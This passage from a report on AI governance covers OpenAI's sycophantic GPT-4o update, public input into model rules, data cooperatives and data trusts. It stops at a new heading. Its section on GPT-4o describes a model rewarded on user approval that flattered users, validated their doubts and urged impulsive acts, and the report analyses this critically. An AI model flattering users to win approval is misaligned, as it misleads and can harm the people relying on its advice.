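A user can later turn the setting off, but withdrawing the data she has already contributed looks harder. Apple labels that data with a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to her account. This protects her privacy, but it presumably also makes it hard for Apple to find her old recordings. Removing their influence from models already trained on them, known as unlearning, is a further problem.

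A committee of Apple's board of directors helps oversee privacy, according to the company's *Privacy Governance*, and directors answer to shareholders. Users could each refuse to contribute, but they had no say in whether the policy should change, and anyone who refuses will still use a Siri that has learned from the people who accepted.

### How users' approval made ChatGPT a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides complimenting people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually candid and remains one of the best public records of how a company makes these decisions.

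OpenAI trains its models with a mixture of reward signals and sets the weight of each. The signals measure whether a response is correct, whether it is safe or follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

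A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a response's total reward is

R = (1 − w) · main score + w · user approval

where w is the weight on approval. An honest response has a main score of 0.7 and an approval score of 0.6. A flattering response has 0.5 and 0.9. The honest one gets the higher total as long as w is below 0.4. Now suppose three teams each propose a change that moves 0.15 of the weight towards whatever pleases users. Any one of them is harmless, because the honest response still wins by 0.685 to 0.56. With all three, w is 0.45, and the flattering response wins by 0.68 to 0.655. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its weights.)

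Before launch, OpenAI put the model through four kinds of check:

- automated tests of its abilities and behaviour;
- conversations with experienced staff, who judged how it felt to use;
- safety tests, which concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide;
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

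The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and didn't explicitly mention flattery. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

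The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The case is good evidence that adding up people's approval is a poor way to find out what serves them. People enjoy encouragement when they rate a response, but the harm from a bad decision comes later, after they have rated it. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test was also a weak safeguard against this fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up clicks as the new reward, and a model trained to collect approval will tend to do well on a test of approval,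 whatever else is wrong with it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal, because the company changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as an early one.

Keeping the click data on users' phones would not have helped. Federated training would have protected users' conversations, but the model would still have learned the same behavior from them. It might also have delayed the discovery, since staff who can't read the conversations behind a high score have fewer ways to notice that it comes from bad responses.

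The episode also shows an advantage of company control. OpenAI had kept the old version, controlled the servers and needed nobody's permission, so it could undo its mistake five days after the rollout began. A cooperative that first had to hold a vote of 200,000 members would have been slower, although a sensible one would let its staff withdraw a dangerous model and explain why afterwards.

This fault was easy to spot, though, and users mocked the new ChatGPT in public within days. A slight bias against a small group would probably have lasted much longer. Rolling back the update also didn't resolve every complaint about flattery. The death at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI* happened about two weeks before the update, so that case concerns an earlier version.

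OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when users rate the model well. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has kept to them.

### What happens when companies ask the public

OpenAI also said after the GPT-4o affair that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Anthropic had tried something similar two years earlier.

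In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They produced more than 1,100 statements about how an AI should behave and cast about 38,000 votes.

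The voters fell into two broad opinion groups, and the organisers looked for statements that both supported. Polis scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement with 70% support in each group (0.49) scores higher than one with 90% in one group and 50% in the other (0.45). This method left out the most contentious questions, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty. Researchers then removed duplicates and turned the remaining statements into principles that a training program could use.

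About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one experimental model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them about equally helpful and harmless, and the public's model showed less social bias. This suggested that a company could use principles written by outsiders without making its model worse.

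But Anthropic treated the model trained on the public's constitution as research. A thousand people had helped write that constitution, and Anthropic chose one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution it used for Claude 3, released in 2024.

OpenAI's exercise in 2025 was more international. OpenAI first ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which it mentioned when it updated the Model Spec early that year. It then recruited about 1,000 more people in 19 countries and reported the results in *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants had to read English. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of 37 people in each of the other countries. An estimate of national opinion from a random sample of that size could easily be off by 16 percentage points.

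Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts and used models to write the responses. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, so that researchers could compare the rules with the public's preferences.

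People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most about honesty, fairness and objectivity, and less about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate people's agreement with the Spec, as OpenAI partly concedes, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Some of the agreement could reflect what the model had learned about people rather than what the Spec required.

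Where people disagreed with the rules, OpenAI looked for changes to the rules in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model proposed a change and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read people's explanations and proposed a change, and a model checked whether the explanations supported it. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want an assistant to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

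OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. Some of their caution was reasonable, because a person who ranks four responses to one political question can't see what would happen if millions of people used the same permission to produce propaganda. But OpenAI also said that the public was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, so people had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It reported changes to the text of the rules, but no test of whether a model trained on the new text suited the participants better.

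In Meta's Community Alignment project, also from 2025, researchers worked on an earlier step, choosing which responses people compare. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. People can't show a preference for something different by rating such similar responses, so the researchers had a model write sets of responses that were deliberately varied. They collected nearly 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in the same five countries and published them for anyone to use.

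The dataset therefore helps with the problem of the missing option, but it gives its contributors no power over Meta, which could still choose whether to use the data in its own products.

The main weakness of these exercises is that the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the results. The small number of participants matters less. A well-drawn sample of 1,000 can measure national opinion to within about three percentage points, and OpenAI would have had much the same power to ignore the answers if it had asked all 500 million users. A stronger version would commit the company beforehand to adopt any proposal that passed a stated threshold, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed to adopting such proposals. Anthropic did not hold another public vote for its 2026 constitution, although that document is far longer than the one the public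 helped to write and deals with much harder questions.

### Should the company keep control?

The best argument for leaving the company in charge is that it can act quickly, and the GPT-4o case supports this. The company also has more expertise than the public. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its users had missed, and few members of the public would know how to check whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. People can also sue the company, which can usually pay damages.

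Users do have some influence, because they can complain or leave. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many people protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026, and users had no vote on either decision. The protest worked for a while because the users were numerous, loud and in some cases paying, and a small group with a more serious complaint might have been ignored.

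Threatening to leave gives customers less power over the company than it does with most products. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor, but the ratings she has already given stay in the model and continue to affect the answers other people get. She also loses whatever small influence she had over the next version. If the competitor sets its rules in the same way, she will have no more say there than she had before.

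The company's financial interest is a more serious objection. An assistant that pleases people is likely to keep them coming back, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to value the signal that misled it in April 2025. The state attorneys general now suing OpenAI accuse it of trying to make users dependent. OpenAI's account fits a more innocent explanation, in which staff trusted a number that had usually been useful. But the company had the same financial incentive either way, and its own employees decided whether to trust the signal.

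Users might not have chosen better. The people in the A/B test liked the flattering model, and users might well have approved it in a vote that week. The GPT-4o protest later that year suggests that many would have voted for a warmer model than OpenAI's staff thought wise. Voting on single responses, or on a model after a few days' use, has the same weakness as the thumbs-up button. Users could choose differently if they voted on the rules themselves after time to discuss them, and the participants in Anthropic's experiment asked for objectivity rather than praise.

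The argument that a company can decide quickly applies only to some decisions. Someone has to be able to withdraw a harmful model at any hour, and a company is well placed to do it. But OpenAI was under no such pressure when it decided to reward thumbs-up clicks, and it could have explained that choice to its users, or asked them about it, before training the model on their clicks.

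## What have data cooperatives achieved?

A data cooperative would give users the right to make such choices without waiting for a company to ask. Its members own it, pool their data or data rights, and vote on how others may use the data. The oldest have run for more than a decade, and some have given people control over research that uses their records. But most have stayed small and relied on grants. There is no well-known case of a data cooperative deciding how a general-purpose AI assistant should behave.

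### How one works

The details vary, but a typical data cooperative works like this:

1. A person joins, usually by paying a fee or buying a share, and decides what data to contribute.
2. Each member gets one vote, however much data or money she has put in. The members elect a board, which hires staff.
3. A university, city or company applies to use the data. The board or an elected ethics committee examines the proposal, and some cooperatives then ask each member as well.
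4. The cooperative grants a licence that says what the outside user may do with the data and at what price.
5. The cooperative covers its costs, then either divides what is left among the members or reinvests it.

Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, distinguish cooperatives from data trusts, data commons and data unions. In a trust, trustees make the decisions. A commons, such as the free map OpenStreetMap, serves the public and often has no fixed membership. A data union bargains with buyers over the price of its members' data, and its members may have little say in anything else.

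A data cooperative's power over a model aligned on its members' data would come mostly from the licence. The licence could require a company to test the tuned model on questions the members had chosen, or to withdraw the model if the members voted against it. A licence that covered only the data would leave the company free to use the model as it wished.

### Why bargain together?

In 2019, the MIT researchers Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland proposed that data cooperatives should be modelled on credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the idea, members would own the organisation that curates and analyses their data. The model is attractive because credit unions already look after sensitive records for over 142 million Americans.

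Cooperatives in other industries have lasted. In *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025), the head of the main American cooperative association writes that over 60% of the country's nearly 1,700 farm cooperatives are more than 50 years old, though this figure leaves out those that have closed. He also credits favourable tax rules, antitrust exemptions and federal loans, which data cooperatives mostly lack.

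The main argument for joining a data cooperative is bargaining power. A company can train much the same model without any one user's data, so it has no reason to negotiate with her. But it may have to negotiate with a large group of users who threaten to withhold their data, a tactic that researchers call a data strike.

To estimate the damage a strike would do, suppose the part of a model's error that more data could remove is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of contributors. The exponent is invented, but additional data does usually help less and less. If one person leaves a pool of 2 million, this removable error rises by 0.000005%. If 200,000 members of a cooperative leave together, it rises by 1.1%, which the company could probably tolerate. But if those 200,000 are nine tenths of the contributors who speak a particular language, the removable error in that language rises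 by 26%. A cooperative of Welsh speakers or kidney patients may therefore have more power than a much larger one whose members resemble the other contributors.

Differential privacy doesn't take this power away, because its limit on one person's influence, a factor of e^ε, grows to e^(kε) for k people acting together and soon becomes too loose to constrain them.

A strike works only if the company can't get the data elsewhere. A farmer who sells her milk to one dairy can't sell the same milk to another, but many data cooperatives hold copies of records that a company or hospital also keeps. Alignment data on phones gives a cooperative more leverage, because a person's private drafts and corrections may exist nowhere else. The company can still hire raters, generate artificial comparisons or use the thumbs-up clicks of the cooperative's own members. A strike also affects only future training.

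Members will not earn much either. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Reddit then had about 73 million daily users, so the deal was worth roughly 80 cents per user per year. A cooperative that obtained ten times as much would have $8 per member each year to cover staff, security and legal advice before it paid a dividend. Control over their data is a better reason for people to join, though they may have to pay for it.

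### What became of the best-known cooperatives?

Researchers from two Swiss universities founded MIDATA, one of the oldest data cooperatives, in 2015. People can open an account and store encrypted copies of their health data in it. When researchers want to use the data, an ethics committee elected by the members reviews the project, and each account holder then decides for herself whether to take part. According to MIDATA's *Cooperative*, she can also withdraw her data at any time.

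Any payment from researchers goes to the MIDATA cooperative, according to *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, onlineinfo.ch's unofficial copy of its entry in the Swiss commercial register. MIDATA compares contributing data to giving blood and reinvests its profits. Reinvesting them avoids tiny dividends and discourages people from signing up just for the money.

A hay fever app that stored its data with MIDATA had 8,100 registered users by July 2018. Only members of the cooperative can vote, and opening an account doesn't make someone a member. Membership is open to Swiss residents and cost 40 francs in the cooperative's early years. MIDATA doesn't state in its description of itself how many people have joined, how many of them vote or how much it earns, so outsiders can't judge how democratic it is in practice. It was still active in June 2026. In *My Data*, MIDATA congratulates the team behind SERO,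 a suicide-prevention app, on winning a medical award in March 2026.

Salus Coop, a non-profit founded in Barcelona in 2017, set out to make more varied health data available to more researchers and help citizens manage it for the common good (Guanyabens, 2020, *SALUSCOOP*). Guanyabens complained that people have legal rights over their health data but often can't get hold of it, which is a serious obstacle for a cooperative that relies on members to bring copies. Salus Coop's best-known product is a licence for donating data to health research, and Nicole and colleagues still listed it as an example of data donation in 2025.

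Posmo, another Swiss cooperative, was founded in May 2020 and then began collecting data on how people travel. Its members elect both the management and an ethics council, which must approve every outside project. In a pilot that started in August 2022, residents of Zurich recorded their journeys and Posmo gave the city anonymous totals for planning cycle routes. According to *The data cooperative* (Strohm, 2022), the pilot's two main challenges were finding people willing to contribute and the ethical risk of collecting such sensitive data. Strohm says Posmo was considering prizes and payments to attract contributors.

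Driver's Seat is the clearest example of a cooperative that ran into trouble. It started in the United States in 2019 with an app that showed ride-hail and delivery drivers what they really earned from companies such as Uber. It planned to fund itself by selling data to local and state governments, according to DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*. Drivers who became members could share in the profits and run for the board.

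The Driver's Seat app had more than 5,000 users by December 2022, up from 2,000 in September 2021, and they reported earning 13% more on average, according to Orchi's *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands*. Orchi worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded Driver's Seat. The earnings figure has no comparison group, so some of the increase may have had other causes. Other backers included the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Mozilla. The Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data* mentions the Mozilla grant.

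Driver's Seat had grants and investors, but it didn't become a lasting business. In March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed it as having ten members and being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with funding and competition as its challenges. The Worker's Algorithm Observatory, a research project at Princeton University, now runs the app and promises in *WAO Driver's Seat* that it will stay free. Drivers can still use it and contribute to research.

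Cooperatives whose members are organisations have an easier start. JoinData, a Dutch cooperative for farm data, launched in 2017 with the support of large agricultural businesses, including the dairy cooperative FrieslandCampina. Farmers use it to permit or stop the exchange of their farm data between companies. The companies already needed the data, so JoinData didn't have to create demand for it.

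The American Credit Union Data Exchange, formed in 2023, comes closest to Hardjono and Pentland's model but reverses part of it. Credit unions pool anonymised customer data, and approved investors, retailers and technology companies can pay for access. The income covers costs and goes back to the credit unions. Credit union executives fill the board, so customers have no direct vote on who may buy access to their data.

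The artists' cooperative TRANSFER gives contributors a more direct say. It grew out of a gallery that opened in 2013 and announced in 2023 that it would hand itself over to its artists. Each artist keeps an archive on a drive in the studio, with encrypted backups on other members' drives. Every quarter the members vote on spending, new members, projects and the care of the data. They also intend to negotiate the terms of AI training together. Members can take their work out of the archive, but they can't remove it from a model that has already been trained on it.

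In July 2025, though, TRANSFER was not yet legally a cooperative. It planned to incorporate in Colorado that summer, and in the meantime an arts non-profit sponsored it and four grants paid for its work. It plans to earn commission on art sales later. TRANSFER has an advantage over a cooperative of phone users because collectors already pay for digital artworks, and a single one can be worth a great deal.

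Most of this evidence comes from founders and funders, who have good reason to be optimistic. But Nicole and colleagues, who support the model, concede that organisations founded as data cooperatives are still largely in development.

### Do members actually vote?

Mendonça and colleagues count member engagement and scale among the main problems of the cooperative model, and the two are connected. Everyone in a cooperative of a dozen artists knows what a vote is about, but in one with 200,000 members and a turnout of 5%, a majority of 5,001 voters can decide for everyone. Those who vote are likely to differ from other members, perhaps in having more free time or stronger opinions about technology. A random sample of 1,000 members would probably give a better picture of what the membership wants.

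Large cooperatives can get members to vote when the question is clear enough. In 2022, the Swiss supermarket cooperative Migros asked its members whether to end its traditional ban on selling alcohol. About 630,000 voted, a turnout of 29%, and a majority in each of its ten regions wanted to keep the ban. This was a decision about values, and the members gave up convenience and income to uphold them. Asking whether an AI assistant should discuss suicide methods with adults might attract a similar turnout. Far fewer people would vote on whether the adaptive weighting parameter should be 0.1, even though a technical choice of that kind can determine which response wins, as in the example with groups A, B and C.

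A founder may also be reluctant to let members vote early. User Cooperative, an American start-up developing a web browser, promises its members a vote on anything from the privacy policy to lines of code. But to prevent an early takeover, it has postponed all member voting until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in cumulative revenue. A few hundred organised newcomers could indeed capture a young cooperative. Under this rule, however, a million people could contribute data for years without a vote, and they would never get one if the cooperative never reached both thresholds.

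Even if every member voted, the result would represent only the people who joined. A cooperative of privacy enthusiasts might train an assistant that won't remember anything, and a relative who shared the device might find it useless. Recruiting a wider mix of members and publishing a comparison between them and the wider population would help, but a small cooperative can't afford either.

### Would they last? Ostrom's test

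Elinor Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics partly for showing that communities can manage shared resources without a private owner or the state. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some centuries old, and identified eight principles that the long-lasting ones tended to follow. Garrido-Merchán restates these principles for AI. A data cooperative for alignment would compare with the principles as follows.

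1. The community knows who belongs and what it shares. MIDATA does, but Ana's phone also holds messages from friends who haven't joined anything.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what members receive bears a sensible relation to what they contribute. User Cooperative plans to divide its profits by clicks, so a member who reloaded pages all day would earn more. Paying for preference comparisons in this way would reward haste.
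3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. Members usually can, but a non-member such as David, the patient in the earlier example, can't.
4. Members, or people answerable to them, monitor the resource. MIDATA logs each access to data, and Posmo's ethics council supervises its management. After an outsider has trained a model, somebody would have to monitor that too.
5. Penalties begin small and increase. A cooperative could suspend a careless licensee before cancelling the licence, but it can't easily take back a model.
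6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. A quarterly vote is too slow for someone who thinks a company is misusing her data today.
7. The authorities allow the community to organise itself. Existing cooperative law already does this in many countries.
8. Larger systems consist of smaller self-governing ones. More than 900 separate cooperatives supply rural electricity in the United States, and MIDATA hopes to support a family of national cooperatives. Cooperatives in different countries could similarly share a base model and each tune its own version.

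Data cooperatives do fairly well on this test when the resource is the data, but much worse on monitoring and penalties when it is the model, which usually belongs to someone else.

The test also needs care because data, unlike fish, doesn't run out. Garrido-Merchán, following Ostrom's later work with Charlotte Hess, replies that the work of curating, hosting and protecting data can. Driver's Seat supports his point, since it had plenty of trip records and was still looking for money. But Ostrom's villagers had a strong reason to attend meetings because they depended on their fishery or canal for a living, whereas most people can ignore a data cooperative without noticing any loss.

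### Tokens and licences instead of membership

Two newer forms do without the cooperative's general meeting. Vana, a network that grew out of research at MIT, lets people contribute data to pools that they govern with tokens, which are units recorded on a blockchain that holders can vote with or sell. One pool attracted about 140,000 Reddit users after it opened in April 2024. At the price in Google's deal, their posts would have earned them about $115,000 a year in total. Reddit objected to the pool and could still sell the same posts itself.

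Selling tokens solves the cooperative's difficulty in raising money, but it also lets investors buy control. Suppose 100,000 contributors hold ten tokens each, and an investor buys 400,000 of the million tokens from them. If contributors vote with only a tenth of their remaining 600,000 tokens, the investor wins by 400,000 to 60,000. Under one member, one vote, the investor would have a single vote. Nicole and colleagues warn that participation in token-governed organisations can be shallow and unequal.

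Vana has come closer to training a language model than most cooperatives. In 2025 it supplied data, including private messages from X, Reddit and Telegram, for Collective-1, a 7-billion-parameter model that the start-up Flower AI trained across scattered computers. Contributors agreed to the use of their private data in this general-purpose model, but supplying it did not in itself give them a vote on what the model should refuse.

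Mozilla launched the Mozilla Data Collective in 2025 as a marketplace where communities and organisations license datasets they have made, such as recordings of a minority language. They set the terms on which others may download the data, including price, purpose and who may apply. A small language group can therefore quickly turn down an arms manufacturer or charge a technology company, without having to persuade thousands of strangers in a vote. Individual speakers have less protection, since their influence depends on how their own community makes decisions. The community also has to find out for itself whether a buyer has broken the terms, which is hard once a model has been trained on the data.

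### Has a cooperative ever set a model's values?

None of the cooperatives and pools above appears to have decided how a general assistant should behave. The closest example may be the National Information Solutions Cooperative, which is owned by more than 950 American utility and broadband cooperatives and has developed AI tools for maintenance and customer service. Someone there must have decided how the customer service tool should treat people. But its members are utilities, so at least two elections separate a household with an overdue electricity bill from that decision.

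The Inference Cooperative, which the media scholar Nathan Schneider started in September 2026, gives individuals a more direct role. Its members use a shared chat service to access existing open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Schneider's first charter gave him all the power but had to be changed once there were 50 members. The cooperative reached that number in about a month, according to Schneider (2026) in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, and members can now adopt binding policies and dismiss him as manager. They can also choose among models that run in sealed hardware, models that run on renewable energy and models developed as public goods.

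This gives members real power over a service, but it doesn't let them set a model's values. They can replace a model that flatters them with another on offer. They haven't trained one to behave as they would like, and the developers of the models they use have no duty to listen to them. Schneider calls those models "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy", and he hopes the cooperative can demand more as it grows.

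The forms differ most in who has the last word on the model:

| | Who decides how the data is used | Who controls a model trained on it | Who answers for harm | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDATA | Each account holder, after ethics review | Normally the researchers | MIDATA for the data it holds; researchers for their model | Researchers who use the data |
| Driver's Seat (before the move to Princeton) | Drivers and an elected board | The cooperative for its own analysis; buyers for theirs | Whoever supplied the analysis | Mostly foundations and investors |
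| TRANSFER | Artists, with quarterly votes | Whoever trains it, unless a licence says otherwise | Normally the model's provider | Grants; later, commission on sales |
| Vana pool | Token holders | Depends on the pool's agreement | Often unclear, as a pool may not be a legal person | Data buyers and investors |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Whoever owns the dataset | The licensee, within the terms | Normally the model's provider | Licensees and Mozilla |
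| Inference Cooperative | Members, for the service they share | The original developer | Probably its non-profit sponsor, Metagov, for the service | Members' dues |

A cooperative that released a model itself would also take on the liability for it.

Computing costs probably don't stop cooperatives from going further. Tuning the assistant in David's case on comparisons from 200,000 members would take about 10²¹ operations. A single data-centre chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish in about 700 hours. Renting it at $3 an hour would cost about $2,100, or one cent per member. Tuning the assistant on members' phones would be far harder, but a cooperative could instead ask members to send in comparisons they were happy to share.

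Staff, safety tests and insurance would cost far more than the chip. The Inference Cooperative charges members at least $5 a month, though many pay $15, and gives each of them $15 of credit to spend on AI. If all 50 of its early members had paid $15, it would have taken in $750 a month and had little left after they used their credit. A cooperative could start with something smaller than a general assistant, such as a translation tool for a language whose speakers are mostly members. Members would know better than any company what a good answer looks like, and the tool's mistakes would be less likely to put someone in hospital than a general assistant's.

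## What have data trusts achieved?

A data cooperative depends on its members voting, and many won't. A data trust lets people leave the decisions to a trustee, who has a legal duty to put their interests before her own. Lawyers have discussed the idea since at least 2004, and governments have paid for several trials. Hardly any of these trials led to a working trust, and none has governed how an AI assistant behaves.

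### How a trust works

In a trust, the settlor hands over something valuable, the trustee holds and manages it, and the beneficiary benefits from it. English courts developed trusts about 700 years ago, partly to help landowners who had put their land in a friend's name before going on crusade. If the friend refused to give the land back, ordinary law treated him as the owner, but a separate court, the court of equity, made him keep his promise.

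Suppose Ana and other phone users put their data rights in trust. They would be both settlors and beneficiaries, and an independent professional would be the trustee. The trustee would owe them undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the usual duty to take reasonable care. She could accept the pay the trust's terms allow, but she would break her duty if she took a commission from the coordinator, even if the deal was good for Ana. A court could replace her or order her to keep to the terms.

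In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence proposed that people should be able to choose among many data trusts. One might give researchers free access to health data, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. People could switch trusts when their views changed, and each trustee would bargain with companies on behalf of all members. The data could stay in a store under each person's control while the trustee exercised the rights over it, which would suit alignment data on phones.

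The trustee's power would come mainly from the right to portability, which would let her take data to organisations that accept the trust's terms, and the right to erasure, which would let her withdraw it from those that don't. Both rights are weaker in European law than the plan requires. Companies can refuse erasure in some circumstances, and they have a month to answer an access request, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence want computers to handle these requests in milliseconds. Erasure also achieves little once a company has trained a model on the data. A trustee for alignment data would therefore have to agree terms with the coordinator before the first round of training.

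Delacroix and Lawrence rejected a simpler idea from the American law professor Jack Balkin, who wanted technology companies themselves to accept a duty of loyalty to their users. Such a company would also have to make money for its shareholders, so they compare it to a doctor who profits from the drugs she prescribes. The same conflict could arise if an AI assistant's flattery were profitable for the company but bad for its users.

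### Can anyone hold data in trust?

A trust needs property for the trustee to hold, and lawyers disagree about whether data qualifies. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes the use of data, asked Queen Mary University of London and two law firms for advice. Their 2019 report for the ODI, *Data trusts*, concluded that data can't be the kind of property a trust requires.

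Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the trustee can hold rights instead of the data itself. When trustees keep money in a bank account, for example, they hold a right to demand payment from the bank. A trustee could similarly hold Ana's rights to obtain, move and erase her data. In *Data trusts in 2020*, Hardinges reports that the law professor Ben McFarlane made much the same argument. Hardinges, who worked for the ODI, thought its projects could go ahead without settling the matter, because other legal forms can impose similar duties.

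The argument about rights seems sound, but another obstacle is that the GDPR doesn't provide for Ana to hand over her rights of access, portability and erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that legislators would have to change this. The GDPR does let her appoint a suitable non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for her.

Data trusts face a further difficulty in civil-law countries, whose legal systems owe more to Roman law than to English courts. Most of these countries have no trust in their own law, and German law recognises property only in physical objects. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that other legal offices serve a similar purpose there and that trusts can operate in some of these countries. But people also need rights to put in trust, and these differ from country to country, as noted at a 2021 workshop held by the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme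 based at Cambridge. The Isle of Man, by contrast, has gone furthest in treating data itself as an asset, with a legal framework that ring-fences it, according to the consultancy Comsure's *Isle of Man Edges Ahead in the Data Economy*.

### Trusts in name only

Many so-called data trusts have no trustee. A 2017 report for the British government helped to popularise the phrase, using it for a repeatable set of terms on which organisations could share data to develop AI. Companies then began selling "data trust" software, including a platform for making money from data. Hardinges notes that critics have accused some users of the phrase of "trusts-washing".

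Other organisations have some features of a trust. UK Biobank, which holds genetic data and samples from about half a million people, is a charitable company whose directors also have the duties of charity trustees. But they owe those duties to the charity's purposes, so a participant can't insist that they put her interests first. Facebook used a trust under Delaware law to set up the independent board that reviews its decisions about removing posts, but that trust doesn't manage users' data on their behalf.

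As the beneficiary of a trust, Ana could take her trustee to court if something went wrong, but she usually can't enforce a contract between two companies that share her data.

### What happened in the trials

The ODI ran three publicly funded pilots between December 2018 and March 2019. They covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and city services in Greenwich, such as parking and electric car charging. The ODI found plenty of interest in data trusts and thought they could help where the parties had conflicting interests. But it mainly used the pilots to explore how a trust might work. When the pilots ended, the wildlife group was still looking for money to set one up.

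In October 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a much larger "civic data trust" to govern data from Quayside, a district it wanted to develop in Toronto, as the Global Solutions Initiative recounts. Ann Cavoukian, a prominent privacy expert, resigned as an adviser that month because Sidewalk Labs wouldn't guarantee that everyone collecting data there would immediately remove identifying details. In 2019 the company acknowledged that the renamed Urban Data Trust would not legally be a trust. That October it dropped the idea after negotiating with the public agency responsible for the site.

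The project collapsed in May 2020. Sidewalk Labs blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so the collapse isn't good evidence against data trusts. The earlier retreat is more instructive. The company that wanted to build the district had also designed the body that would oversee its data, so residents had little reason to trust that body.

The Data Trusts Initiative tried to start with communities instead. Gardner (2022) announced two of its pilots, one in the Devon fishing town of Brixham and one for a Scottish project on health in pregnancy and childhood. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) also lists a General Practice Data Trust, for records held by family doctors.

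The General Practice Data Trust studied what might reassure patients after more than a million people had opted out of a government data-sharing plan. Despite its name, it never aimed to become a working trust, according to Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024) in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*. The researchers surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups. Participants supported sharing data to benefit the health service. The researchers recommended a charitable incorporated organisation, a form of charity that can make contracts in its own name. The focus groups included many people with professional knowledge of health care, so other patients might be harder to persuade.

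The Scottish team published a paper in July 2023 on the opportunities and challenges of data trusts in health research, listed in the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*. Neither that project nor Brixham seems to have led to a lasting trust. *Creating real-world data trusts*, which summarises work for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, suggests why this is hard. Its evidence came from 45 practitioners and researchers and a review of 11 jurisdictions. Projects struggled to perform all the functions of a data trust, and the role of trustee, which is essential to any trust, needed further development.

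Only one project is known to have created a data trust under trust law. In February 2023, Jersey's technology agency, Digital Jersey, launched LifeCycle, which gave 500 cyclists bike lights that recorded braking, swerving and road conditions. Local organisations could apply to see the anonymous results. Digital Jersey's *Jersey Data Trusts* describes it as the first data trust to use a legally valid trust structure; earlier ones had used contracts or companies. Digital Jersey's *LifeCycle data trust* now refers to the project in the past tense, but the BBC's *AI data experiment helping miscarriage research* reports plans for a second trust with the University of Southampton.

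No data trust in the strict sense is known to be operating in 2026, unless the miscarriage trust has opened. Nobody keeps a register, so a small private trust could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would have had to advertise for members. LifeCycle suggests that the legal form can work in Jersey, but it didn't test whether a trustee could stand up to a large technology company.

### The choirs that consented to training

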